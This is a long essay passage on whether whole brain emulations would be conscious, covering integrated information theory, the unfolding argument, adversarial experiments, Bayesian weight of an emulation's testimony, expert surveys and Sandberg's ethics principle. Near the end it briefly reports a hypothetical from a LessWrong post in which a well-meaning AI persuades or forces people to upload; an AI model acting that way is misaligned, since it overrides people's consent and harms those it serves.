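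### Loops in the brain and loops in the program

When someone looks at a picture, activity sweeps through the visual cortex in about a tenth of a second, from areas that detect edges to areas that recognize objects. According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, this first sweep is unconscious. The person consciously sees the picture only when the later areas send signals back to the earlier ones, forming a loop in which they influence one another.

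It is unclear whether a computer running an emulation has such feedback loops. Its program does, because it calculates the state of early visual neurons from the previous state of later ones, and vice versa. But in the hardware, no wire runs from one simulated neuron to another. A processor updates the neurons in turn, and it would work in much the same way if the simulated brain had no feedback.

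*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) surveys scientific theories of consciousness for what they imply about AI systems. For Lamme's recurrent processing theory, it looks for recurrence in the algorithm, which fits its working assumption of computational functionalism. Lamme's evidence doesn't show whether that assumption is right, because any loop in a brain's processing is also a loop in its tissue.

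### A simulated field

The electric and magnetic fields of active neurons combine into a single field that extends through the brain. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposes that this field is the physical basis of consciousness. A brain's information is spread across billions of separate cells, but the field brings it together, which McFadden thinks explains why experience is unified. He also thinks the field influences behaviour by making some neurons more likely to fire.

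A program could calculate the strength of this field at every point, and might have to if the field affects when neurons fire, but the result would be a list of numbers rather than a field. The computer's circuits also produce electromagnetic fields, but these depend on the layout of the chips, and engineers try to stop them from interfering with the calculation. On McFadden's theory, the emulation could therefore behave just like the original person and have no experiences. A machine that generated a field like the brain's might be conscious whatever it was made of.

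It is hard to explain why an electromagnetic field would give rise to experience. The brain's field is physically continuous, but so is the field around a kitchen appliance, and continuity alone does not explain why information should feel unified to anyone. The field's influence on neurons does little to show that an emulation would lack experience, since an emulation could include that influence in its calculations.

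### What integrated information measures

Integrated information theory leads to the most precise argument against conscious emulations. Tononi, who devised the theory, starts with experience, whereas most researchers start with the brain and look for processes that accompany experience. In *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Boly list five properties that they think every possible experience has: it exists for whoever is having it, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. It is unified in the sense that someone looking at a bedroom, for example, sees the left and right sides together, not in two separate experiences.

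Tononi then requires the physical basis of consciousness to have matching properties, which he defines in terms of cause and effect. An experience exists for itself, so its basis must have effects on itself. An experience is also unified, so its basis must affect itself as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not.

Integrated information, written φ, measures how much a system's effects on itself would change if someone divided it. To calculate φ, a researcher needs to know how each part responds to the others. They then imagine blocking the signals from one group of parts to another and replacing them with random noise. Suppose the intact system would go into a certain next state with probability p, and the divided system would do so with probability q. A simplified measure of the difference is

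φ = p log₂(p/q)

In the full theory, the researcher makes a similar calculation for the system's causes and takes the smaller of the two results. They also have to find the division that makes the least difference, and this division may block signals in only one direction.

In Kanai and Ma's two-part machine, for example, x copies y and y copies x while the input is 0. If x is 1 and y is 0, then at the next step y is certain to be 1 and x to be 0, so p = 1. If a coin toss replaces the signal from x to y, y has only an even chance of being 1, so q = ½ and φ = log₂ 2 = 1. Replacing the signal from y to x instead gives the same result.

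Suppose instead that x takes its value from outside the machine and passes it to y, and that y sends nothing back. Blocking signals from y to x would then make no difference, so p = q and φ is 0. φ is also 0 for any feedforward system, meaning one in which signals only travel forwards, however large it is and whatever it can do.

In a brain, many overlapping groups of neurons have some integrated information. Tononi counts only the group with the most, which he calls a complex, as conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain that two people in conversation influence each other, but each brain is much more integrated than the pair, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair. The same reasoning rules out an experience belonging to the whole country in Block's nation of China.

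Some facts about the brain fit integrated information theory well. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it do not seem to become less conscious. Tononi and Koch point out that it consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should have little integrated information. Researchers have also found that a magnetic pulse sent into the brain of someone awake sets off a widespread and complicated pattern of activity, while in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics the response stays local or becomes uniform.

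The pulse test results are evidence that consciousness in people depends on how well the cortex integrates information. But other theories that involve widespread communication in the brain can explain them too, and the test is only a rough substitute for φ, which nobody can calculate exactly for a brain. A simulated pulse would also set off the same complicated pattern in an emulation, even though Tononi thinks an emulation would have almost no experience.

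### Why the hardware counts

Tononi and Koch argue that an emulation need not have the same integrated information (φ) as a brain, even if it reproduces the causes and effects among the brain's neurons. They say that a value calculated from the program would be only a simulated φ. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself, and likewise, they argue, a computer that simulates a conscious brain does not become conscious. To find out whether the computer has experiences, they say, one has to examine how its transistors and other physical parts affect one another.

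This resembles Searle's argument about the storm, but unlike Searle, Tononi and Koch can say what the computer lacks. Anyone who accepts Tononi's definitions can in principle calculate a machine's φ from its circuit diagram.

Tononi and Koch expect a computer's φ to be low because each transistor has very few inputs and outputs. They suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes, each changing at the speed of the computer's clock.

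Chalmers could object that simulated neurons are physically real too, since the voltages stored in the computer's memory affect one another. Tononi allows the parts of a complex to be large units made up of smaller ones, so perhaps the memory cells and circuits behind each simulated neuron could count as one unit. But Marshall, Findlay and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) that a large unit must itself be integrated. The circuits behind one simulated neuron probably would not be integrated, since they include a processor that also simulates millions of other neurons.

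Unlike Kanai and Ma, Tononi also gives a rule for choosing the level of description that matters, which is to pick the level with the most integrated information. Functionalists who think the level of simulated neurons is the right one need their own rule for choosing it.

### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a computer small enough to analyse. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the example. The system to be simulated has four logic gates (P, Q, R and S), which form a single complex with φ above 0. The computer has 117 gates. Like any stored-program computer, it keeps a description of the simulated system in memory and uses it to work out each new state from the last one. The computer is functionally equivalent to the four gates, but as a whole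 it has a φ of 0.

There are 2¹¹⁶ − 1 ways to divide 117 gates into two groups, or more than 10³⁴. But finding one division that makes no difference is enough to show that φ is 0. Computers tend to have such divisions. For example, a clock usually sends signals to the other circuits and receives none back.

Some small parts of the computer, including the clock and the memory registers, have a φ above 0. But their cause-and-effect structure is unrelated to P, Q, R and S, and would be the same if the computer were simulating another system. Tononi and Boly say that the result holds for computers of any size. If they are right, a computer's parts would have much the same minimal experience, if any, whether it was running a happy upload, an upload in agony or a spreadsheet.

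Findlay and colleagues are a little more cautious about brains, saying that a computer could "possibly" simulate a person's neurons without replicating the person's experience. Marshall and colleagues say researchers still have to study whether some computers might be conscious because of their physical structure. The 117-gate machine is also far simpler than a modern processor.

The example shows that a computer can do exactly what another system does without having the same integrated information. It doesn't show that experience depends on integrated information, so it gives functionalists no reason to change their minds unless they already find Tononi's theory convincing.

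### Hardware built like a brain

Integrated information theory does not require neurons for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were similar enough. A machine with a separate circuit for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse might have a great deal of integrated information. Many existing neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, might not, because they save space by using one circuit for many neurons in turn.

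The same upload might therefore be conscious on one machine and not on another, although it would say the same things on both. Someone who believed the theory and wanted to upload would have a reason to insist on different hardware, but not necessarily to give up. Hardware design would also matter in gradual uploading. Chips inside the head that kept all the neurons' connections might preserve the brain's integration, but devices that passed every signal to a computer outside the head probably would not.

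The theory also implies that some very simple machines are conscious. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory has a minimal experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it did nothing intelligent. Aaronson considered this a refutation of the theory, but Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and rejected the intuition that it could not be.

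Functionalists can't easily side with Aaronson, since they also ask people to distrust their intuitions about whether a system of water pipes or the population of China could have a mind. But the grid still makes Tononi's theory a less attractive basis for judging emulations. Anyone who accepts it has to believe that a grid of logic gates could have a rich experience while an upload describing its childhood has none.

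### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument against the theory. It relies on the fact that any network with loops has a feedforward counterpart that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, at least for a limited time.

To build the counterpart, an engineer replaces repeated steps with extra parts. Suppose the two-part machine runs for three steps with its input at 0. The engineer makes four layers, each with its own x and y. The first layer holds the starting values, and each later layer computes its values from the layer before. The last layer ends up in the same state as the original machine, but no signal has gone back to an earlier part. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that a network of n units running for T steps can be unfolded this way into n(T + 1) units, and that the result always has a φ of 0.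 Unfolding one second of activity in 86 billion neurons, in one-millisecond steps, would take about 86 trillion units.

The same paper gives an example in which the feedforward network needs no extra units. It compares two networks of four unreliable units. In the first, each unit responds to the other three, while in the second, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. An experimenter could set the first unit of either network, wait two steps, and then read the same unit in the first network or the third unit in the chain. In both cases, the experimenter would read the original value about 58 percent of the time, although only the first network has any integrated information. The networks match only at a delay of two steps, so the example is much more limited than full unfolding.

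Doerig and colleagues use unfolding to argue that nobody could test the theory. Researchers check theories of consciousness against what people say and do. If someone unfolded a person's brain, the feedforward version would say and do the same things in every experiment, but the theory implies that it would not be conscious. Researchers who trusted its reports would have to conclude that the theory was false, and those who didn't would have no other evidence to test it with. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that this is a problem for any theory that ties consciousness to a causal structure regardless of the system's outward behaviour.

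Supporters of integrated information theory accept that such systems are possible. Tononi and Koch had already written in 2014 that a feedforward system that behaved like a person would be a "perfect" zombie. Supporters reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, and that systems that do the same things can be very different inside. They propose testing the theory on healthy people, whose reports are trustworthy, before extending it to machines. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2021 that appealing to first-person experience cannot rescue the theory.

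The plan to test the theory on people first is reasonable, since scientists often apply well-tested theories to cases they can't check. But every conscious person has both an integrated brain and a particular functional organization, so a successful test would equally support Tononi's view and the view that consciousness depends on that organization. The two views disagree only about systems such as emulations.

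To break the tie, Tononi must rely on his argument from the properties of experience. A functionalist can agree that every experience is unified and still deny that its physical basis must have a high φ. An upload's program would combine information from its simulated eyes and ears just as a brain does, and perhaps that is all the unity experience requires. Tononi thinks the unity must be in the hardware because an experience exists for itself, while a program exists only for those who interpret it. This reopens the dispute between Lerchner and Kanai over whether a computer's organization is real without an interpreter.

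The unfolding argument doesn't help supporters of emulation as much as it may seem to. An unfolded brain has a different internal organization from the original, so Chalmers's principle does not imply that it would be conscious. If inputs and outputs were the only possible evidence, nobody could have a reason to think an emulation was more likely to be conscious than a behavioural imitation.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) extends the problem to most theories. If a theory's predictions can vary while a system's reports stay the same, swapping the system for another that gives the same reports will produce a mismatch between predictions and reports, which falsifies the theory. If the theory ties experience so closely to reports that no mismatch is possible, no experiment can falsify it.

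### Testing two theories against each other

The largest attempt to choose between theories of consciousness is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025). It compared the theories of Dehaene and Tononi, who both took part. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on the experiment and on which results would count against their theory. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

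The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for certain targets, but the researchers were mainly interested in how their brains responded to the other images. The researchers measured blood flow in 120 participants and magnetic fields outside the head in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

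Dehaene's theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw. Tononi's predicted that the back of the cortex would be enough. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy using electrode recordings from the back of the cortex, and about 70 percent using recordings from the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from the recordings at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones, although the participants could plainly see the direction. Adding the prefrontal recordings to the others did not improve accuracy.

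The theories also differed on timing. Dehaene expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, because the person's experience changed both times. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when an image appeared, but none of the 655 analysed showed the predicted pair of responses. This was the most serious problem for his theory. Tononi expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the image did. Only 25 of 657 electrodes there did so, but that was enough to pass the test the two sides had agreed on. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

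Tononi's theory did worst on communication between areas. It predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronized with areas specialized for faces or objects for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchronization. This may be partly because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Dehaene's theory predicted brief communication with the prefrontal cortex. The agreed measure did not support this prediction either, but another measure that the researchers tried afterwards did.

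These results make some claims about the brain less likely, but they reveal little about emulations. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain because, they say, the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. Dehaene could move the workspace to another part of the cortex and still hold that broadcasting makes information conscious, and an emulation would still broadcast. Tononi could revise his claims about the visual areas without changing the definition of φ, and an ordinary computer would still have very little of it. Recordings from an accurate emulation of a participant's brain would also match the participant's own, including the missing second ignition, whether or not the emulation was conscious.

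*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, argues that the experiment revealed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Researchers may get better measurements from animals, in which they can record many single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

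Integrated information theory makes a more distinctive prediction about neurons that are not firing. Tononi and Koch think these silent neurons contribute to an experience because they could have fired, so their silence makes a difference to the rest of the system. If researchers disabled them with a drug or with light, the person's experience should change, even though the neurons were already silent. Most other theories predict no change. But if every other neuron carried on as before, the person would give the same report whichever theory was right.

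## Why does not knowing the mechanism leave the question open?

Every creature that we know to be conscious has a working brain, and every working brain has both a particular functional organization and a particular biology. The drug studies, the experiments on roused monkeys and the large test of two theories all involved living brains, so none of them separated organization from biology. Statisticians call two such factors confounded. If everyone in a trial who took a new drug also went on a diet, and they got better, we couldn't tell whether the drug or the diet was responsible.

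### The case nobody has observed

| | Living brain tissue | No living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| **Organized like an awake brain** | Awake person: conscious | Emulation: unknown |
| **Not organized like an awake brain** | Person under deep propofol anaesthesia: apparently unconscious | Stone: presumably not conscious |

The two cases on the left of the table show that living tissue is not enough for consciousness, because an anaesthetized brain is alive too. Something about the activity of a waking brain also matters. Two hypotheses fit these cases equally well. One is that the right organization is enough for consciousness, and the other is that consciousness also needs living tissue. They disagree only about the emulation. More brain scans would not decide between them, because the scans would all be of living brains, which belong on the left of the table.

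An emulation would provide the missing case, but researchers would also need a way to tell whether it was conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says that no theory is developed enough for us to trust any measurement of consciousness. She adds that even if one were, predictions that held for human brains might not hold for machines. Testing integrated information theory on people first has the same problem.

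Even if we knew everything about the emulation's inner workings, we might not know whether it was conscious. Chalmers illustrates this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all about the physical processes involved in colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. If the story is right, a complete physical description of a mouse would not tell us what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything. Some philosophers reject this conclusion, but they don't have an agreed theory of which physical systems are conscious, so the builders of an emulation could look up every number in it and still not know whether it felt anything.

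Chalmers thinks we should start by assuming that both biological and nonbiological systems can be conscious, because nobody knows of a difference in principle that would make only biological ones conscious. This is reasonable, but people often fail to identify a difference that matters. Eighteenth-century naval doctors could not have said why fresh lemon juice worked better against scurvy than juice boiled down to a syrup. Boiling destroyed much of the vitamin C, which nobody had discovered yet.

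A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, adds that "biological" is too fuzzy a category to be fundamentally important. That counts against a vague appeal to life, but less against Block's quite specific suggestion about electrical and chemical signals. The post concludes that emulations would probably be conscious. The main doubt it raises is that the truth may be some third view that nobody has thought of, which might or might not imply that emulations are conscious.

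### Why an exact duplicate needs no theory

Not knowing the mechanism matters much less when we ask whether a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person would be conscious. Consciousness might depend on the pattern of neural firing, serotonin, the brain's electromagnetic field or something undiscovered, but the duplicate would have all of them. We only have to assume that the same physical conditions produce the same experiences. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul might deny this, but most people on both sides of the dispute over emulation accept it.

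Such a duplicate is like a second piece of willow bark, which should ease pain as well as the first. An emulation is like the pill without any bark, because it always leaves something out, even if only the brain's molecules. To conclude that the omission doesn't matter, we need a theory of what consciousness depends on, or at least a good argument that it doesn't depend on what was left out.

The more of the brain a copy leaves out, the more theory we need to judge whether it is conscious. A brain of artificial cells might meet Block's and Seth's requirements for consciousness, and a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron might meet Tononi's. A program on an ordinary computer would meet none of these requirements, so anyone who expects it to be conscious has to be confident that all three theorists are wrong.

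*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes an argument by Tyler Bancroft that seems not to need a theory of consciousness. Neuroscientists generally accept that the brain produces consciousness. The brain processes information through the activity of its cells, which obey the laws of physics. Mathematics can therefore describe the cells as precisely as we like, and computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that we must consider the possibility that simulated brains are conscious.

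The conclusion that simulated brains might be conscious is correct, but it doesn't establish that they would be. Bancroft's argument shows that a computer could work out what a brain would do. A simulated calculator really calculates, while simulated water isn't wet, and the argument doesn't show which of these cases experience resembles.

Sandberg has described emulation as a programme for testing its own assumptions. His list of them, quoted by Chomanski, includes functionalism, computability and scale separation. An attempt to build an emulation would test the last two. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, or if no level of detail were enough, the model would not behave like a brain. But a model that worked perfectly would not confirm functionalism about consciousness, because many biological naturalists also expect that such a model could work perfectly, though they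 don't expect it to feel anything.

### What would the emulation's word be worth?

The obvious way to find out whether an emulated person is conscious is to ask. We can calculate how much the answer should change our minds with Bayes' theorem, which in this case is

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the report would be if the emulation were conscious with how probable it would be if the emulation were not.

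Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a certain functional isomorph is conscious. They ask it, and it says, "I am conscious." The original person would have said so, and an isomorph says whatever the original would have said, so it was certain to give this report whether or not it is conscious. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability is still 0.6.

For comparison, imagine another machine that would claim to be conscious with probability 0.9 if it were conscious and 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so its claim would raise the odds that it is conscious from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability from 0.6 to about 0.82. The isomorph's claim is weaker evidence, even though the isomorph is far more like a person. Its builders made sure it would claim to be conscious, so we learn nothing new when it does.

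More testimony would not help settle whether the isomorph is conscious. It might describe its headache in detail, write a poem about grief, or beg its builders not to switch it off. The original person would have done the same in its place, so each of these also has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does any number of them combined.

We can still trust what people say about their experiences. I know that at least one human is conscious, because I am, and other people resemble me in both organization and biology. So I can reasonably assume that they are conscious too, and use what they say to find out what they are experiencing. An emulation resembles me only in organization, and consciousness might depend on biology.

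### The same words for the same reasons

The best reply to this argument is based on what causes the emulation's words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made it in the comments on the LessWrong post. He imagined that researchers had found no detectable difference between how simulated and real parts of synapses behaved, and that the emulated person could not notice any difference from the inside. He said he would then be so sure the emulation was conscious that he would not bother to consider alternatives.

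Yudkowsky accepted that a program designed to talk as if it were conscious might do so for very different reasons than people do. But engineers who copy synapses are not trying to produce talk about consciousness. If the copy talked about consciousness anyway, he thought it would be an unbelievable accident for that talk to have a different cause than it has in people.

The argument is more troubling for biological naturalists when applied to people. Suppose they say that the emulation's organization fully explains why it claims to be conscious, and that it would make this claim whether or not it felt anything. A living brain has the same organization, so that should fully explain why people claim to be conscious too. But then experience seems to play no part in the explanation, and people who say they are conscious are right only by luck. Yudkowsky has long argued for this kind of reason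 that "zombies", beings that match people but have no experience, make no sense. Chalmers calls the task of explaining why people say such things about consciousness the "meta-problem". A solution in terms of organization would apply equally to people and their emulations.

A commenter on the post replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that the same signals would cause the same reports. The question is whether experience causes them. A biological naturalist can develop this into a good answer. A tractor can replace a horse in pulling a plough, but this does not show that the horse wasn't pulling. On this view, experience in a person is a certain kind of activity in living tissue, and that activity causes the person to say "I am conscious." In an emulation, a calculation produces the same statement. Consciousness therefore explains what people say, even though something else could have made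 them say it.

The calculation would lead to the same words because the engineers designed it to have the same effects as the activity it replaced, so the match would not be an accident. They would have copied the effects of experience without knowing it.

But this answer requires biological naturalists to accept one of two claims. Either people know their own experiences more directly than through signals that a calculation could also send, as the doubters in the fading qualia argument have to say, or experience has no effect on what anyone says. If they accept the second claim, they can't use consciousness to explain their own belief in it. Functionalists don't have this difficulty, since on their view the organization that produces reports of experience also makes those reports true.

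That is an advantage for functionalism, and it might persuade someone to raise their probability that organization is enough from 0.6 to, say, 0.75. But they could do this before anyone switched the emulation on. Their reasons would be the argument about causes and the fact that the engineers copied those causes, so hearing the emulation speak would still add no evidence.

Yudkowsky also thought that if the copying left out something essential to consciousness, the emulated person would notice. Another commenter pointed out that some people with brain damage cannot recognize what is wrong with them, even when shown convincing proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this might happen, but expected such a person to become much worse at writing philosophy papers about consciousness. This would be a useful sign if losing consciousness also changed how the emulation worked. But a perfect isomorph works just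 as the original brain did, so it would write equally good philosophy even if it were not conscious.

### Three conditions

A disagreement about whether an emulation would be conscious is often several disagreements at once. For a program on a computer to be conscious because of its organization, three things must be true:

1. The right organization is enough for consciousness.
2. The model reproduces that organization at the relevant grain.
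3. The computer really implements the organization, in whatever sense consciousness requires.

If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are true, we can multiply them to get the probability that all three are. Here is an illustrative example:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 ≈ 0.34

Nobody has measured these numbers, and another person could reasonably choose very different ones. But the example shows that someone can think each condition is likely and still think the emulation is probably not conscious.

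The conditions also help sort the objections. Seth and Block doubt the first condition. The worm studies raise doubts about the second, at least for models that contain only the wiring, and Penrose thinks no program could ever meet it. Tononi and Koch would accept a silicon brain with the right physical structure, so their main objection to ordinary computers is about the third. Answering one objection doesn't answer the others. For example, a perfect model of the brain's chemistry would not reassure Tononi if it ran on an ordinary computer.

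Starting from the same illustrative numbers, we can see what different discoveries would do.

| Discovery | Calculation | Probability that the emulation is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.34 |
| The model certainly has the relevant grain | 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The model is probably too coarse | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.10 |
| The hardware certainly implements the organization | 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 | 0.42 |
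| The grain and the hardware are both certainly right | 0.6 × 1 × 1 | 0.60 |

Neuroscience can do the most to make the second number more accurate, by comparing models with living animals as the worm researchers did. The number may fall if a model turns out to leave out something important. Engineers can raise the third number by building hardware whose physical connections match the brain's, although they can't determine whether consciousness requires such hardware. Neither kind of work does much to change the first number, so in this example even perfect neuroscience and engineering would leave the probability at 0.6.

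Neuroscience might not fully determine the second number either. Experiments can show which details affect a brain's activity and behaviour. If organization is enough for consciousness, consciousness presumably requires no finer detail than that, but it could require less, as it would if global workspace theory were right. So a model that reproduced every detail that affects behaviour would be a safe choice for a functionalist, though it might include more detail than necessary.

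The emulation's own reports can help here too. They are worthless as evidence about a system that we already know to be an isomorph, but the builders of a real emulation would not be sure that they had made one. Suppose that a model with the relevant grain is certain to talk like the original person, while a model without it has only an even chance of doing so. If the emulation talks like the original, the second probability rises from 0.7 to

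0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

and the overall probability rises from 0.34 to about 0.40. The conversation has provided some evidence that the copying worked. It has provided none that a successful copy would be conscious.

### What do experts think?

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked how likely it was that digital minds were possible in principle. The median answer was 90 percent, and the most common answer was 100 percent.

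They also asked how likely it was that some systems of particular kinds could, in principle, have subjective experiences.

| Kind of system | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations, such as whole brain emulations | 88% | 81.3% |
| Other systems, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 76.4% |
| Machine learning systems, such as large language models | 70% | 64.7% |

The 88 percent is much higher than the 0.34 in the example, but the two figures measure different things. Survey participants considered whether any brain simulation could be conscious in principle, so they could imagine one with as much detail as it needed and the best possible computer. The 88 percent is therefore closest to the first number in the example, with part of the third, and does not measure how likely a particular emulation would be to feel anything.

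Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. They also mention a 2020 survey in which only 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, although no other view was more popular. The two results are at least partly compatible, because someone can doubt that consciousness is just a matter of function and still expect an emulation to be conscious, as Chalmers does. But the comparison suggests a different group of experts might have given a lower figure.

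Many participants cited a link between experience and functional organization as a reason to think an emulated brain could be conscious, and some mentioned the gradual replacement argument. Skeptics doubted computational functionalism, suggested that experience might need a biological substrate, or worried about theories that nobody has imagined yet. One participant thought that neuromorphic systems were better candidates than brain simulations because more assumptions have to be true for a simulation to be conscious.

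Some participants also gave the lack of evidence for a biological requirement as a reason to think digital minds are possible. This reason is weaker than it sounds because organization and biology are confounded, so we would have no direct evidence of a biological requirement even if there were one. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has found a conscious machine gives biological naturalists little support.

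A survey of neuroscientists is more relevant to the second number. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports responses from 312 neuroscientists, collected between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory or related subjects, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12 percent of those invited from the first group and 7 percent from the second responded. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not attract emulation enthusiasts in particular.

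The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copied the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Participants estimated the probability that such an emulation could, in theory, accurately reproduce the original's "long-term memory behavior". The researchers asked about two situations:

- Scientists have a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, but recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species. The median estimate was 40 percent.
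- Scientists also have detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells, and the map is fine enough to show whatever memory depends on. The median estimate was 62 percent.

Participants were not asked about consciousness, so these figures don't estimate how likely it is. Someone could have answered 100 percent while believing that no emulation would ever feel anything. We also can't multiply 62 percent by the 88 percent from the other survey to get an overall probability, because the surveys had different participants and different questions, and someone who answers that a brain simulation could be conscious in principle is already imagining a good one.

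The answers do show that neuroscientists are uncertain about which level of physical detail matters, even for memory, which is much easier to test than consciousness. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Most thought the arrangement of atoms within those molecules could be ignored. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no consensus on what mattered at scales between molecules and structures about 500 nanometres across.

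Survey respondents also estimated the probability that a preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41 percent, but respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, a commentary on the survey, suggests that the doubters mostly thought scientists would also need recordings of the brain in action. Researchers can investigate that disagreement with better recordings and models, but they have no similar way to investigate whether a good model of a brain would have experiences.

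### Sandberg's principle

People who build emulations will have to decide how to treat them before anyone knows whether they are conscious. Sandberg, who published a paper on the ethics of brain emulation in 2014, advises treating every emulation as if it "could have the same mental properties" as its original, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Someone can follow this advice while thinking that the emulation is probably not conscious.

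Sandberg explained the idea with a laboratory rat in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If a researcher pinches a real rat's tail, the rat squeals and runs away, and strict rules govern such treatment of research animals. Suppose the researcher puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches the tail of an emulated rat. Under Sandberg's principle, they should treat the emulated rat like a real one unless there is evidence that it differs. He suggested that virtual painkillers might work better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

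The principle makes sense when caution takes little effort. If there is a 34 percent chance that the emulated rat feels pain, and preventing the pain takes a few lines of code, the researcher should write the code. But the evidence Sandberg would accept against consciousness mostly concerns whether the copying worked. He said that electrical activity inside the emulation that looked nothing like a real animal's would suggest the simulation was not close at all. If the emulation did have the right activity, no evidence of this kind could show that it felt nothing, so the researcher would have to treat it as a rat indefinitely.

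Assuming an emulation is like its original may also not be cautious enough. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's worry that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of deficits and suffer from them. Sandberg himself says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that early scans might be flawed and produce emulations with brain damage. A flawed emulation of a healthy rat might be in constant distress, and a researcher who assumed it felt like a healthy rat would not look for the problem.

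In other cases the principle could cause harm by being too cautious. Part of the purpose of emulating animals is to avoid experimenting on real ones. Suppose a laboratory has to do a painful experiment on either 100 real rats or 100 emulated ones. We are sure that real rats feel pain, and we think there is a 34 percent chance that the emulated ones do, and that their pain would be no worse. The expected number of rats in pain is then 100 if the laboratory uses real rats and 34 if it uses emulated ones. A researcher who gave both groups the same protection would have no reason to choose the emulated rats, although choosing them would probably prevent a lot of suffering.

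The most serious objection concerns people considering destructive uploading. Assuming that an emulation is conscious is safer when researchers might hurt it, but the same assumption is dangerous for someone about to have their brain destroyed, because if it is wrong, there may be nobody left to have any experiences. The LessWrong post describes a version of this danger in which a well-meaning AI decides that everyone would be better off as an upload and persuades or forces them to become one. A person could therefore reasonably refuse both to hurt an emulated rat and to be uploaded.

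## Could an experiment show that an emulation is conscious?

An accurate emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so researchers have proposed other ways to find out. Two of the proposals rely on reports from someone whose brain is still partly alive. Another measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse instead of relying on reports.

Ideally, a test would convince people whatever theory of consciousness they held. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) call this a neutral test. They don't expect any test to satisfy everyone, but a test that satisfied most people would be very useful while there is no agreed theory.

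### Replacing part of a brain and checking for a loss

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed the chip test in a 2019 book. In the test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small region of someone's brain and switch on a silicon chip that does the region's work. The person then attends closely to their experience. If the taste of coffee or part of the visual field has gone, they say so and the procedure stops. If nothing seems to have changed, the doctors move on to the next region. Silicon passes the test if the doctors replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss.

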